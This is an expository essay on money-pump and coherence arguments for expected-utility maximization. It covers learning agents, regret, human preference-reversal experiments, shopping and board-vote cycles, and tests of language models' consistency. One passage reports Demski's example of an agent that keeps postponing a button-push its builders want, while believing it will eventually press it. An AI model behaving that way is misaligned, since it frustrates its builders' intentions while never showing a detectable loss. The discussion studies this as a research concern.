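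The result closest to expected-utility maximization concerns lotteries. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a lottery that pays 1 with a 70 per cent chance and otherwise 0. Consider a hypothesis that recommends the lottery and promises 0.69. The lottery pays 0.01 more than that on average, so by the law of large numbers the hypothesis's record rises without limit as it is tested, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The same argument works for any promise below 0.7, so in the limit the agent must earn at least 0.7 per round on average, which it can do only by almost always taking the lottery. The argument fails for a promise of exactly 0.7, because runs of bad luck could repeatedly take the record below any given level.

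More generally, if a fast program can compute the expected rewards of the lotteries on offer, a BRIA learns to do at least as well on average as the best of them. The definition of a BRIA doesn't use probabilities or expected values, but the agent still ends up acting on them. An agent that kept taking the sure 0.6 out of caution would not be a BRIA. This result is the strongest formal support in either theory for the idea that learning moves agents toward expected-utility maximization, and it doesn't require the agent to avoid every small loss.

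The support is weaker when the reward depends on another agent. Suppose two BRIAs repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets a reward of 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does, so a player who took the other's choice as fixed and maximized expected reward would defect. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs may end up cooperating nearly always.

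In the proof, each player estimates a reward of, say, 0.5 and occasionally tests hypotheses that predict more, but only in rounds when the other player makes the choice that hurts it most. Testing the hypothesis that defecting yields 1 therefore gives 0.3 every time, so the hypothesis's total shortfall keeps growing and the agent may reject it. Other pairs of BRIAs could settle into defecting almost always. The criterion guarantees each player an average reward of at least 0.3, but knowing the rewards and that both players are BRIAs is not enough to predict which outcome they will reach.

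### A test that never ends

Even an agent that faces no other player may have to accept an unlimited total loss. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer in which option A pays ½, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this round and 0 if it chooses B. The agent can therefore never collect the 1. No agent could know everything and always take the best option here, because whichever option it knew it would take, the other would be worth more.

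A BRIA handles the offer well on average. Option A guarantees ½, so the agent learns to take it in all but a vanishing share of rounds. But it can never stop taking B altogether, for the following reasons:

1. The agent never earns more than ½ in a round, and it may not overestimate on average, so its estimate must be below 1 in infinitely many rounds.
2. The hypothesis "take B, it pays 1" therefore promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often.
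3. By the coverage condition, the record of this hypothesis must tend to minus infinity.
4. Each test earns 0 against a promise of 1, so it lowers the record by exactly 1. The agent must therefore run infinitely many tests.
5. Each test gives up a certain ½, so the total loss has no bound.

A simple example of the auction has only two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 is "take A, it pays ½", and hypothesis 2 is "take B, it pays 1". Ties go to hypothesis 1. After the first round, hypothesis 1 always bids ½. Hypothesis 2 saves its allowance until it has slightly more than ½, wins a round, loses everything and starts again. It wins in rounds 5, 34, 249, 1,837 and 13,571, and then near rounds 100,000 and 741,000. Each wait is about seven times as long as the last.

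| Round T | Tests of B | L(T) | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.0000035 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.000000005 |

The agent meets the vanishing-average standard but fails the finite-loss standard, and so does every other BRIA that has to consider hypothesis 2. Because the criterion sets no minimum rate of testing, a different allowance could make the tests rarer, but no allowance could make them stop. In practice, a loss of 5 units in a billion rounds would be hard to notice in a comparison with rival systems.

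The designer could avoid the loss by leaving "take B, it pays 1" off the list of hypotheses. But the designer would have to know in advance that the hypothesis is useless, and the agent might miss something if the offer ever changed. A person who understood the offer would never take B, but under the BRIA criterion only failed tests count against a hypothesis. The construction of a logical inductor can cap each trader's budget because an inductor can compare its prices with proofs whether or not anyone has bet, whereas a BRIA learns what an option pays only by taking it.

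A test may also lose the agent far more than ½, because keeping rewards between 0 and 1 limits only the immediate loss. Suppose option B permanently destroys the machine that gives the rewards, so that every option yields 0 from then on. A BRIA that tries B in round 5 can still meet both conditions by lowering its estimates toward 0 and continuing to test hypotheses that promise more, all of which fail. The conditions apply only to the choices the agent actually faces, and after round 5 none of those choices offers any reward.

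### Regret is not the same as sure loss

Statisticians have long known that learning what options are worth has a cost that never stops growing. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, consider a slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out at random with its own unknown average. They define a player's regret after T pulls as

R(T) = T × μ* − (the player's expected total winnings),

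where μ* is the average payout of the best arm. Their theorem covers rules that do well whatever the true averages are, in the sense that regret always grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Under any such rule, the player's regret must grow at least in proportion to log T, unless all arms are equally good. They also construct rules that achieve the lowest possible rate.

Suppose one arm pays $1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. The number of times the player has to pull the worse arm is about ln T divided by a measure of how easily the results tell the arms apart, which in this case is

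0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

This comes to about 680 pulls in the first million. Each costs 10 cents on average, so the player's regret is about $68. If she instead gave up on an arm after any fixed number of poor results, she would risk dropping the better one and losing an average of 10 cents on every later pull.

None of this regret is a sure loss, because the player does not know which arm is worse and any pull of the worse arm might pay $1. L(T) therefore stays at zero while R(T) grows. In the offer with A and B, by contrast, the agent's regret is ½ in every round, whatever it does. If it takes A, it gets ½, but B would have given it 1 by the rules of the offer. If it takes B, it gets 0, but A would have given it ½.

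| Case | Sure loss L(T) | Regret R(T) |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machine, played by one of the best rules | 0 | Grows like log T |
| Offer with A and B, always taking A | 0 | T/2 |
| Offer with A and B, the auction with two hypotheses | Grows like log T | T/2 |

Researchers who study bandit problems often require regret per round to go to zero. An agent choosing between A and B could meet this requirement if it had a coin whose results nobody else could predict. If the agent takes A with probability ½, and B is worth 1 only when a separate run of the agent's program takes A, then B is also worth ½ on average, so neither option is better. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that most artificial agents could randomize in this way, but do not think a theory of rational choice should depend on it.

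They also point out that minimizing regret can mean minimizing reward. In one example, an agent takes the first of two options with probability *p*. That option gives a reward of ¼ + *p*/2, and the other gives *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets ¾ per round and has a regret of ¼, since the other option would have given it 1. An agent that always takes the other option gets only ¼ but has no regret. If developers keep the systems that get the most reward, they will keep the one with more regret. The argument about AI therefore needs a standard based on the reward agents actually receive rather than on their regret.

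### Where the rewards come from

Both theories assume a fixed measure of success. A BRIA receives its rewards as numbers, and a logical inductor wins or loses dollars. The representation theorems instead derive a utility function from an agent's preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such function, because if she prefers B to C, C to A, and A to B, no three fixed numbers can match those preferences.

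The theory of BRIAs corrects such an agent only if the rewards already do. Suppose a woman with these preferences gets a reward of 0.6, after the dealer's fee, whenever she swaps an object for one she likes better, and 0.5 when she refuses. A BRIA with these rewards would learn to accept nearly every swap, and the dealer would take her money in nearly every round until she ran out. She would still be doing well by the BRIA criterion, because its immunity to money extraction covers only what the rewards measure.

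The theorems therefore support the claim that an agent with a fixed reward will come to maximize its expected reward in many situations. They don't show that an agent without a fixed reward or utility function will acquire one, and they don't settle whether seeking reward amounts to having a goal.

### Treating values like beliefs

One way to avoid assuming a utility function is to treat values as logical induction treats beliefs, as Demski proposed in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. The post criticizes the view that a utility function must take a complete description of the world and return a number that a program can compute to any precision. Suppose you get 10 units of utility if you ever push a certain button and −10 if you never do. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can return 10 when it finds a push. If there is no push, it keeps reading forever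 without returning −10, so no program can compute this utility function.

An agent could still act on these preferences, because it only needs an expectation that it can update. In Demski's example, the agent gives probability ¼ to pushing the button on day 1, ⅛ to day 2, ¹⁄₁₆ to day 3 and so on, which leaves ½ for never pushing it. Its expected utility starts at 0 and falls to about −3.3 after one day without a push, −6 after two and −7.8 after three. Since pushing the button is worth 10, the agent pushes it at once.

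Demski would go further and let the agent update its expectations of value in any way that traders cannot easily exploit. The agent would then not need a utility function over complete worlds, just as a logical inductor's probabilities need not be consistent on any given day. This rule is close to a finite-loss standard for values.

The post also describes a way for such an agent to fail. If waiting is beneficial, the agent may put off pushing the button every day while remaining confident that it will eventually do so. No number of days without a push can refute this belief, so the agent need never suffer a sure loss, and L(T) can stay at zero even though it never pushes the button. Demski treats this as a possible alignment problem, since the system's builders might strongly object.

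A reviewer of the post argues that the proposal is incomplete because it still needs a language for describing the things that have value, a rule for updating those values, and proofs that the resulting agent behaves sensibly. The reviewer also doubts that expectations are always easier to compute than utilities. Suppose someone picks a program at random and pushes the button when the program finishes, if it ever does. We can compute the probability of what happens over any finite series of days, but no program can compute the probability that the person ever pushes the button.

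Another gap is that it is unclear what would show an agent which of its valuations were wrong, as proofs eventually do for a logical inductor's prices. If nothing ever settles how much an outcome is worth, a trader who bets against a bad valuation can never collect. One reply in the discussion of the post suggests aiming for a limit on total mistakes, as in logical induction, but concedes that this is harder for values than for beliefs.

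*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, another post by Demski, starts from classical decision theory and leaves agents with limited computing power as an eventual goal. It uses a broader class of Dutch books and money pumps to justify a version of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent assigns both probabilities and values to propositions. A critic of the project argued that weaker Dutch books helped with logical uncertainty because that problem really is probability theory with limited computing power. The critic thought that decision-making by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about is not just expected-utility theory with limited computing power, so the same method may not work there.

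Garrabrant's second obstacle supports this worry. An agent learns whether a bit is 0 or 1, each equally likely, and then chooses between 5 and 10 points. When the bit is 1, the agent also receives 100 points if a powerful predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. An agent that takes the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 averages ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = 57.5 points. But once the agent knows that the bit is 0, the 10 is worth more, so an agent based on a logical inductor learns to take it and averages only 10.

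Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to taking the 5. A perfect Bayesian reasoner could do this by using its original probabilities to choose a policy, but Garrabrant did not know how to combine that method with logical uncertainty. A BRIA has the same difficulty because it learns to take whichever option gives the highest reward in the current round, which is always the 10 when the bit is 0.

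One could avoid Garrabrant's first obstacle by saying that the agent that takes $5 every day prefers the $5 because of the order in which its program lists traders. The agent would then have preferences without an explicit utility function, and would lose nothing by its own standards. But this reply relies on being free to choose utilities after the fact, which Bales objected to.

Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor that randomizes its actions could be used to build a BRIA. They also ask whether a stronger version of their criterion would imply the coherence properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for beliefs. The current criterion requires an agent only to choose an option and estimate its reward in each round, so an agent could satisfy it without having consistent probabilities for anything else.

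## Human traders and company boards that lose money to inconsistency

A BRIA has to choose an option and estimate its value. People do both too, and their choices often disagree with their estimates. In the standard experiment, which Slovic and Lichtenstein first reported in 1968, subjects see a "P bet" that offers a large chance of a small prize and a "$ bet" that offers a small chance of a large one. Many subjects choose the P bet when they see the bets together, but put a higher value on the $ bet when they price each one separately. Economists call this pattern preference reversal. The opposite inconsistency is fairly rare. Several economists have tried to eliminate preference reversal by taking money from the people who show it.

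### Pumping people in the laboratory

Suppose the P bet has a 90 per cent chance of paying $10 and the $ bet has a 30 per cent chance of paying $30, so each pays $9 on average. A woman would choose the P bet, but she values it at $8 and the $ bet at $11. An experimenter who holds her to these answers can make three trades with her.

| Trade | Her cash afterwards | What she holds |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the $ bet at her own valuation | −$11 | $ bet |
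| She swaps it for the P bet, which she prefers | −$11 | P bet |
| She sells the P bet at her own valuation | −$3 | Nothing |

She has lost $3, the difference between her two valuations, before anyone has played either bet. She can prevent a repeat by choosing the $ bet instead, or by valuing the $ bet no more than the P bet.

*Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) brought this kind of trading into the study of preference reversal, and *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) made the trades compulsory. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes the design. Subjects whose choices and valuations disagreed had to make a cycle of losing trades, then faced the same bets again and lost more money whenever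 they reversed. They quickly learned to give answers that left nothing to exploit, and they kept doing so with new pairs of bets. This carry-over matters for the finite-loss standard because a trader who had to lose money before fixing each new inconsistency would keep losing for as long as new ones appeared.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether being money-pumped on some bets makes people more consistent about others. After the money pump, their subjects were also more consistent about purely hypothetical bets, on which nobody could have pumped them. The prizes in some of these bets were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Subjects stopped reversing their preferences mainly by lowering their valuations of the $ bet.

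Subjects did not need to lose real money to improve. Cherry and Shogren (2007) reported that subjects who had only heard about money pumps through made-up examples improved in the same way. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, reported that letting subjects watch the lotteries being played before they made any decisions also removed the reversals. An agent with the right information may therefore repair an inconsistency while L(T) is still zero.

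It is less clear what the subjects had learned. According to Loomes and colleagues, Cherry and Shogren's subjects also lowered their valuations of long shots outside the preference-reversal tasks, where their valuations could not contradict a choice. They may have realized that they had been overvaluing long shots, or they may only have learned the rule "quote less for long shots", which protects against this money pump but can lose money elsewhere. Someone who follows that rule and prices the $ bet at $2 is safe from the three trades above, but would accept $2 for a bet that pays $9 on average.

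Eliminating preference reversals would not by itself make someone an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose a man values any gamble at its average payout minus $2 for the worry, and always chooses the option he values more. His choices match his valuations, so the experimenter can't take any money from him. He prefers a sure $7 to an 80 per cent chance of $10, which he values at $6. But if a coin toss decides whether he gets his prize at all, he must choose between a 50 per cent chance of $7, which he values at $1.50, and a 40 per cent chance of $10, which he values at $2. He now prefers the second option. This violates the independence axiom, because adding the same coin toss to both options reversed his preference. Correcting this would take a different money pump, one that exploits violations of independence.

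In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) give a more favourable account of how incentives affect choices. They reanalysed data from existing experiments and found that when subjects had a financial reason to state their true valuations, a model of stable preferences plus random error fitted the results as well as any model could. If that is right, many subjects already had a consistent ranking of the two bets, and the money made them express it more accurately. This is good evidence against the view that people have no stable preferences between such bets, though the four axioms require far more than a stable ranking of two bets.

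### Markets without an exploiter

Loomes and colleagues doubt that the pumping experiments explain much about ordinary markets. In the laboratory, people unsurprisingly react to an obvious loss a few minutes after the answer that caused it. Outside it, such open pumping is rare except in confidence tricks, and people probably protect themselves from those with simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. People with such habits can keep their inconsistent preferences, as can the trader who refuses to deal twice with the same dealer.

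Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested whether repeated trading removes preference reversal when nobody is exploiting it. Subjects priced the bets in an auction, and after five repetitions their bids were generally consistent with their choices.

Loomes and colleagues suggest another explanation for results like these. In these auctions, people name the lowest price they would accept for a bet, and the market price is the second-lowest of these. With more than three sellers, that price is below what the typical seller asked. If people are unsure what a bet is worth and move their asking prices toward the last market price, their asking prices will fall. The fall will be largest for the $ bet, because its big prize makes its value more uncertain. Reversals then become rarer even if nobody has noticed an inconsistency. In Cox and Grether's data, asking prices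 did follow earlier market prices.

When Loomes and colleagues controlled for this drift in their own experiment, preference reversal did not fade with repeated trading. Repeated trading did reduce the same people's tendency to demand much more to give up a good than they would pay to get it.

They also explain why some errors might persist in a market. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to a woman, but she mistakenly bids $8 in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If her strongest rival bids $10, she doesn't buy the mug, and if that rival bids $3, she gets it for $3, which is less than it is worth to her. Her mistake costs her money only when the strongest rival bid is between $5 and $8. If people correct only the errors that have lost them money, she can go on bidding $8 for years in a market where rival bids never fall in that range. After enough repetition, market prices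 should reflect accurate valuations by the traders who set them, but other traders' valuations may still be wrong.

The field evidence is also mixed. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, found considerable evidence that market experience makes individuals more rational. In a market for sports cards, List had found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. But Loomes and colleagues point out that List also found professional card dealers making a "more is less" error, valuing a set of goods less when it contained something extra. Their trading experience had not given these dealers generally consistent preferences.

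### The price of inconsistent shopping

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculated how much money an exploiter could take from ordinary households, given their supermarket purchases. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, give an example with two goods, which we can call coffee and tea.

| | Coffee | Tea | She buys | She pays | The other month's basket would cost |
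|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 coffee, 2 teas | $5 | $4 |
| Month 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 coffees, 1 tea | $5 | $4 |

Each month she picks one basket although the other is cheaper, so no fixed ranking on which more is better can explain both choices. An exploiter who knows her habits can sell her the basket she wants for $5 each month and buy the other one for $4. After two months he has $2 of her money and the same goods he started with. The money pump index divides this gain by what she spent:

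MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂) = (1 + 1)/(5 + 5) = 20 per cent,

where x₁ and x₂ are the baskets, p₁ and p₂ are the prices in the two months, and p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Longer cycles add one term for each basket.

She wastes the $2 even if no exploiter ever appears. As Lanier and colleagues observe, she could have bought the same two baskets in the opposite order for $8.

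Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households, from 1991 to 1993, divided into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 were inconsistent at least once. The index was typically about 6 per cent, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213.

The 6 per cent figure is the cost of a single inconsistency as a share of the spending involved, so it overstates what a household would lose over time. The 26 periods give 325 pairs of baskets to compare, and the median household was inconsistent on two of them. At average spending, two inconsistent pairs would cost about 2 × 6 per cent × $426, or $51, which is less than 1 per cent of what the household spent on food in the two years.

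Nobody collected this money, and Echenique and colleagues call their exploiter a fictional character. The households therefore had little reason to change. The size of the index showed no systematic pattern across the periods compared, so there was no sign that they were becoming more consistent. Poorer, older, less educated and smaller households had higher scores.

The inconsistencies may not be real, because shoppers sometimes used coupons and so didn't pay the shelf prices in the data. Echenique and colleagues found that price errors of this size could account for every violation they observed, although their test is biased toward that conclusion. Passing the consistency test is also weak evidence that a shopper maximizes utility, because random purchases at these prices and budgets rarely contradict each other. In their simulations of shoppers who divided the same budgets at random,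 only three or four in 494 were ever inconsistent.

Changing needs can also look like a money pump. In another example from Lanier and colleagues, a consumer buys one unit of each of two goods when each costs $1, and two units of each when each costs $2. An exploiter who trades against this pattern loses $2 in the first period and gains $4 in the second. But the goods may be festive ones that the consumer wants more of in the holiday season, whatever they cost. The index excludes this case because it counts only cycles in which the exploiter never loses money on a trade.

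Later criticism has mostly concerned how the index is calculated. Even 26 periods of purchases allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, and Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four baskets. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the average and median index are too hard to compute for large datasets. Lanier and colleagues propose measuring the most that an exploiter could extract from all the purchases together without losing money in any round, an amount that a computer can find quickly.

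*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* offers the best evidence on whether consistency is a general trait. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) obtained records of two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, and had the same people make 22 choices about risk. Each time, the customers divided 100 tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out. The researchers scored both sets of choices with the money pump index and three other measures. On every measure, people's consistency in the supermarket was unrelated to their consistency in the experiment.

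Chen and colleagues then gave another 302 customers three experimental tasks, about risk, sharing money and food. Scores on these tasks were moderately correlated, but supermarket scores were only weakly related across types of food or across periods. This limits what we can conclude from the spillovers Cherry and colleagues found, because their subjects also carried the lesson from one experimental task to another. People might learn to avoid money pumps in a laboratory and still shop as inconsistently as before.

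### A board that votes in a circle

Companies face stronger competition than shoppers do, and some make decisions in a way that can produce cyclic preferences. Bales imagines a board of three directors, Alice, Bob and Carol, who decide by majority vote. They rank three options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
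| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director's ranking is consistent. But Alice and Bob outvote Carol to rank X above Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to rank Y above Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to rank Z above X.

Suppose the options are suppliers, the company currently uses X, and a broker charges $1,000 for each change of supplier. If each majority thinks its preferred supplier is worth the fee, the board switches from X to Z, from Z to Y, and from Y back to X, spending $3,000 in total. Every director voted for two of the three changes, but they would all rather have kept X and the money.

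Such cycles need not be common. Three directors can rank three options in 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle. If all 216 were equally likely, a cycle would arise in one in 18 such decisions, and probably in fewer if the directors largely agreed about what the company needs.

The board can stop the loss by comparing two options, putting the winner against the third, and refusing to reopen the matter. The broker can then charge for at most one change. The majority preferences are still cyclic, though, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the board starts with X against Y, X wins and then loses to Z. Starting with Y against Z leads to X, and starting with Z against X leads to Y. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore obtain any of the three outcomes by choosing the order. L(T) does not measure this kind of weakness, because none of the three outcomes is worse for everyone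 than another.

Bales asks why companies still use majority voting, and suggests that the cycles do little harm in practice or that the benefits of voting outweigh them. Both explanations are plausible. To exploit the cycles, a broker would have to know the directors' rankings, have all three options to sell, and find a board willing to change its mind repeatedly. Letting Alice decide everything would end the cycles, but the company would lose whatever Bob's and Carol's judgement adds.

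Competition can preserve even a loss that never ends if voting brings the company larger benefits. Suppose the company loses $3,000 a year to the broker, but the extra directors prevent mistakes that would have cost $50,000. A rival run by Alice alone does worse, so the company with the board has the advantage. The board's sure losses still grow by $3,000 every year and fail all three standards. Competition reliably removes a continuing loss only if a rival can avoid it without giving up something more valuable.

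This example is hypothetical, and Bales describes the argument from boards as suggestive but far from decisive. Boards can have cyclic preferences, but that doesn't show that successful companies have lost money because of them. Shareholders might well lose confidence in a board that paid a broker every month for trades that left the company where it started, and the survival of majority voting isn't evidence against this.

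Bales makes a similar point about democracies, in which one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the next Z to X. A country can lose money by switching between these options and ending up where it started. But it resembles Mr. S. after a change of mind, since no single government needs to have had cyclic preferences.

### Inferring anything about AI

The laboratory experiments show how people learn from their own losses, but the argument about AI depends at least as much on developers keeping some systems and dropping others. Companies are a closer comparison in this respect. However, shareholders may want several directors so that the directors can watch one another, while a developer need not build an AI system out of parts that vote.

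Studying one household's shopping and trading against it is hardly worthwhile for $51 over two years, but if a million copies of an AI system shared the same inconsistency, the same effort could yield $51 million. Bales notes that an adversary might get hold of a system's source code, which would make some kinds of exploitation easier, but leaves open how exploitable AI systems would be. But a developer who found the flaw could correct it in every copy at once, while each household has to learn for itself. People's small losses from inconsistency are therefore a poor guide to how much an AI system would lose before someone repaired it.

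Feedback may matter more than either of these differences. Chu and Chu's subjects improved when each mistake brought a prompt and obvious loss, whereas Loomes and colleagues' subjects kept reversing their preferences in markets where they were not penalized for it. Training can give an AI system prompt feedback on the tasks included in it. If the human results carry over, that feedback should make the system more consistent on those tasks and similar ones, but not necessarily on tasks that look different to the system, even if they test the same axiom.

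## Language models with inconsistent forecasts and preferences

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer most questions correctly and still contradict themselves. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further with feedback on its answers. Feedback on one answer does not show whether that answer is consistent with the model's other answers. Researchers have therefore begun to test the consistency of models' forecasts and preferences directly.

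### The profit an arbitrageur could guarantee

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits prices that don't fit together, could guarantee. They ask a model about related events one at a time and treat its probabilities as the opening prices in a market. Prices rise as the trader buys and fall as he sells. If he moves the price of a claim from *q* to *p*, he gains

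ln(*p*/*q*) dollars if the claim is true, and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) dollars if it is false,

where a negative gain is a loss. The arbitrage measure V is the largest profit he can be sure of by choosing new prices for all the claims.

If a model gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, the trader does best by moving both prices from 0.6 to 0.5.

| | Gain on "rain" | Gain on "no rain" | Total |
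|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | ln(0.5/0.6) = −$0.182 | ln(0.5/0.4) = +$0.223 | +$0.041 |
| It stays dry | ln(0.5/0.4) = +$0.223 | ln(0.5/0.6) = −$0.182 | +$0.041 |

He is sure of about 4 cents. In general, if a model gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its negation,

V(*a*, *b*) = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)),

which is zero when *a* + *b* = 1.

When prices are fixed, as they were for the bookmaker, a trader can multiply any sure profit by raising the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which searches for Dutch books in language models' probabilities, therefore tests only whether a Dutch book exists. In Paleka and colleagues' market, prices move against the trader, which limits his profit, so its size can be used to compare errors. He can make 1 cent from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation, but almost 6 cents from 0.89 and 0.01, although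 both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1.

Paleka and colleagues devised ten such checks and counted a model as failing one if the trader's sure profit was at least 1 cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58 per cent of questions from prediction websites and 52 per cent of those based on news articles. It also failed more than half the time when they only reworded a question. The trader's sure profit averaged about 6 cents per set of questions across all ten checks.

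More consistent models also tended to forecast better. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The correlation between a model's average arbitrage violation and its Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A check on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71, but for negation the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Part of the relationship may arise because more capable models are better at both forecasting and staying consistent.

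Consistency can improve without accuracy, since a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything never fails the negation check. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaces its answers with the prices an arbitrageur would set. It became more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. The experiment did not show the spillovers that economists found in human subjects.

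These models are now old, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that newer systems that work through several steps before forecasting still commonly break elementary laws of probability. For instance, a system might give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5 per cent of the vote than by at least 1 per cent.

Yet *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on a very similar test, which checks that they give bitcoin no higher a probability of ending the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. This is probably because both thresholds belong to a single forecasting event, so a model can consider them together and compare its answers, while the election forecasts come from separate queries. The remedy in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* also relies on this kind of comparison. It collects a system's forecasts on related questions,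 along with the reasoning behind them, and reconciles them. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore come from a lack of shared memory between conversations.

### Preference cycles become rarer

Large models appear more coherent in their preferences than in their forecasts. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They fitted a utility function with random noise to these choices. They judged a model's preferences to be more coherent when this function better predicted choices that had been left out of the fitting.

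They also sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that a model's choices among them would form a cycle. For a model that chose by tossing a coin, this would be 25 per cent. The probability fell sharply as models got larger, and was below 1 per cent for the largest. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest measured utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

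Even a low rate of cycles can give a dealer many opportunities. A set of 500 outcomes contains 20,708,500 possible triples, so if 1 per cent of them were cyclic, there would be about 207,000 cycles. Many would overlap, and correcting one choice could remove several, but a trader who repaired cycles only after losing money on them might need a long time to remove them all.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar when they translated the questions, added typing errors, rephrased them or relabelled the options. Their treatment of order is less reassuring, because they average over both orders, which makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between everything. A dealer could get such a model to accept any swap by listing it first.

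*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on choices that had consequences. Each model chose between two questions or two work tasks and then started on the one it had chosen. On the questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. The correlation was −0.60 without the six models that most favoured options in one position. On the work tasks, the correlation after a similar exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

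Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from the order of the options or from conflicting values. They are right about exploitation, since a dealer gains the same from either kind of cycle. But if weak models have more cycles mainly because they favour the first or second option, the trend shows that capable models no longer do this, and it is much weaker evidence that they have acquired a utility function.

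### Finer tests of preference

A model can have no cycles in its preferences among very different outcomes but still have them when the differences are small. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote six variations of each, giving seven versions ranked from worst to best. Suppose a model would rather see a lake become clean enough to swim in than a new museum open, and also prefers a lake clean enough to drink from to one fit only for swimming. It should then prefer the drinkable lake to the museum. If it prefers the museum, its preferences form a cycle.

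They compared each step of 100 ladders with 30 other outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times. A model passed on a given ladder and outcome if it chose each step at least as often as the one below it.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

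Reasoning before answering helped all four models but lowered the score of another, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Size had no clear effect. GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model that passed 60 per cent of the time, both did better than the larger GPT-5.4. The models did interpret the ladders correctly, choosing the higher step about 97 per cent of the time when Ajayi and colleagues asked them to compare two steps of the same ladder.

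These scores make the models look more exploitable than they probably are. A ladder has six chances to fail, so if each were independent, a model that failed 8 per cent of them would pass about 61 per cent of ladders, close to the average of 59.5 per cent across the models tested. A drop from choosing the lake 18 times in 20 to choosing it 17 times also counts as a failure, but the model still prefers the lake, so a dealer gains nothing. A dealer can rely on a cycle only if the drop reverses the model's usual choice.

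*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the inconsistencies. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, such a ranking implies that it chooses A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model broke this rule significantly on every set of choices, so no such ranking could explain the results. But a model that chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time would break the rule even though its usual choices don't form a cycle. The result is therefore a serious objection to describing a model by one utility function, but it doesn't show that the model would lose much money.

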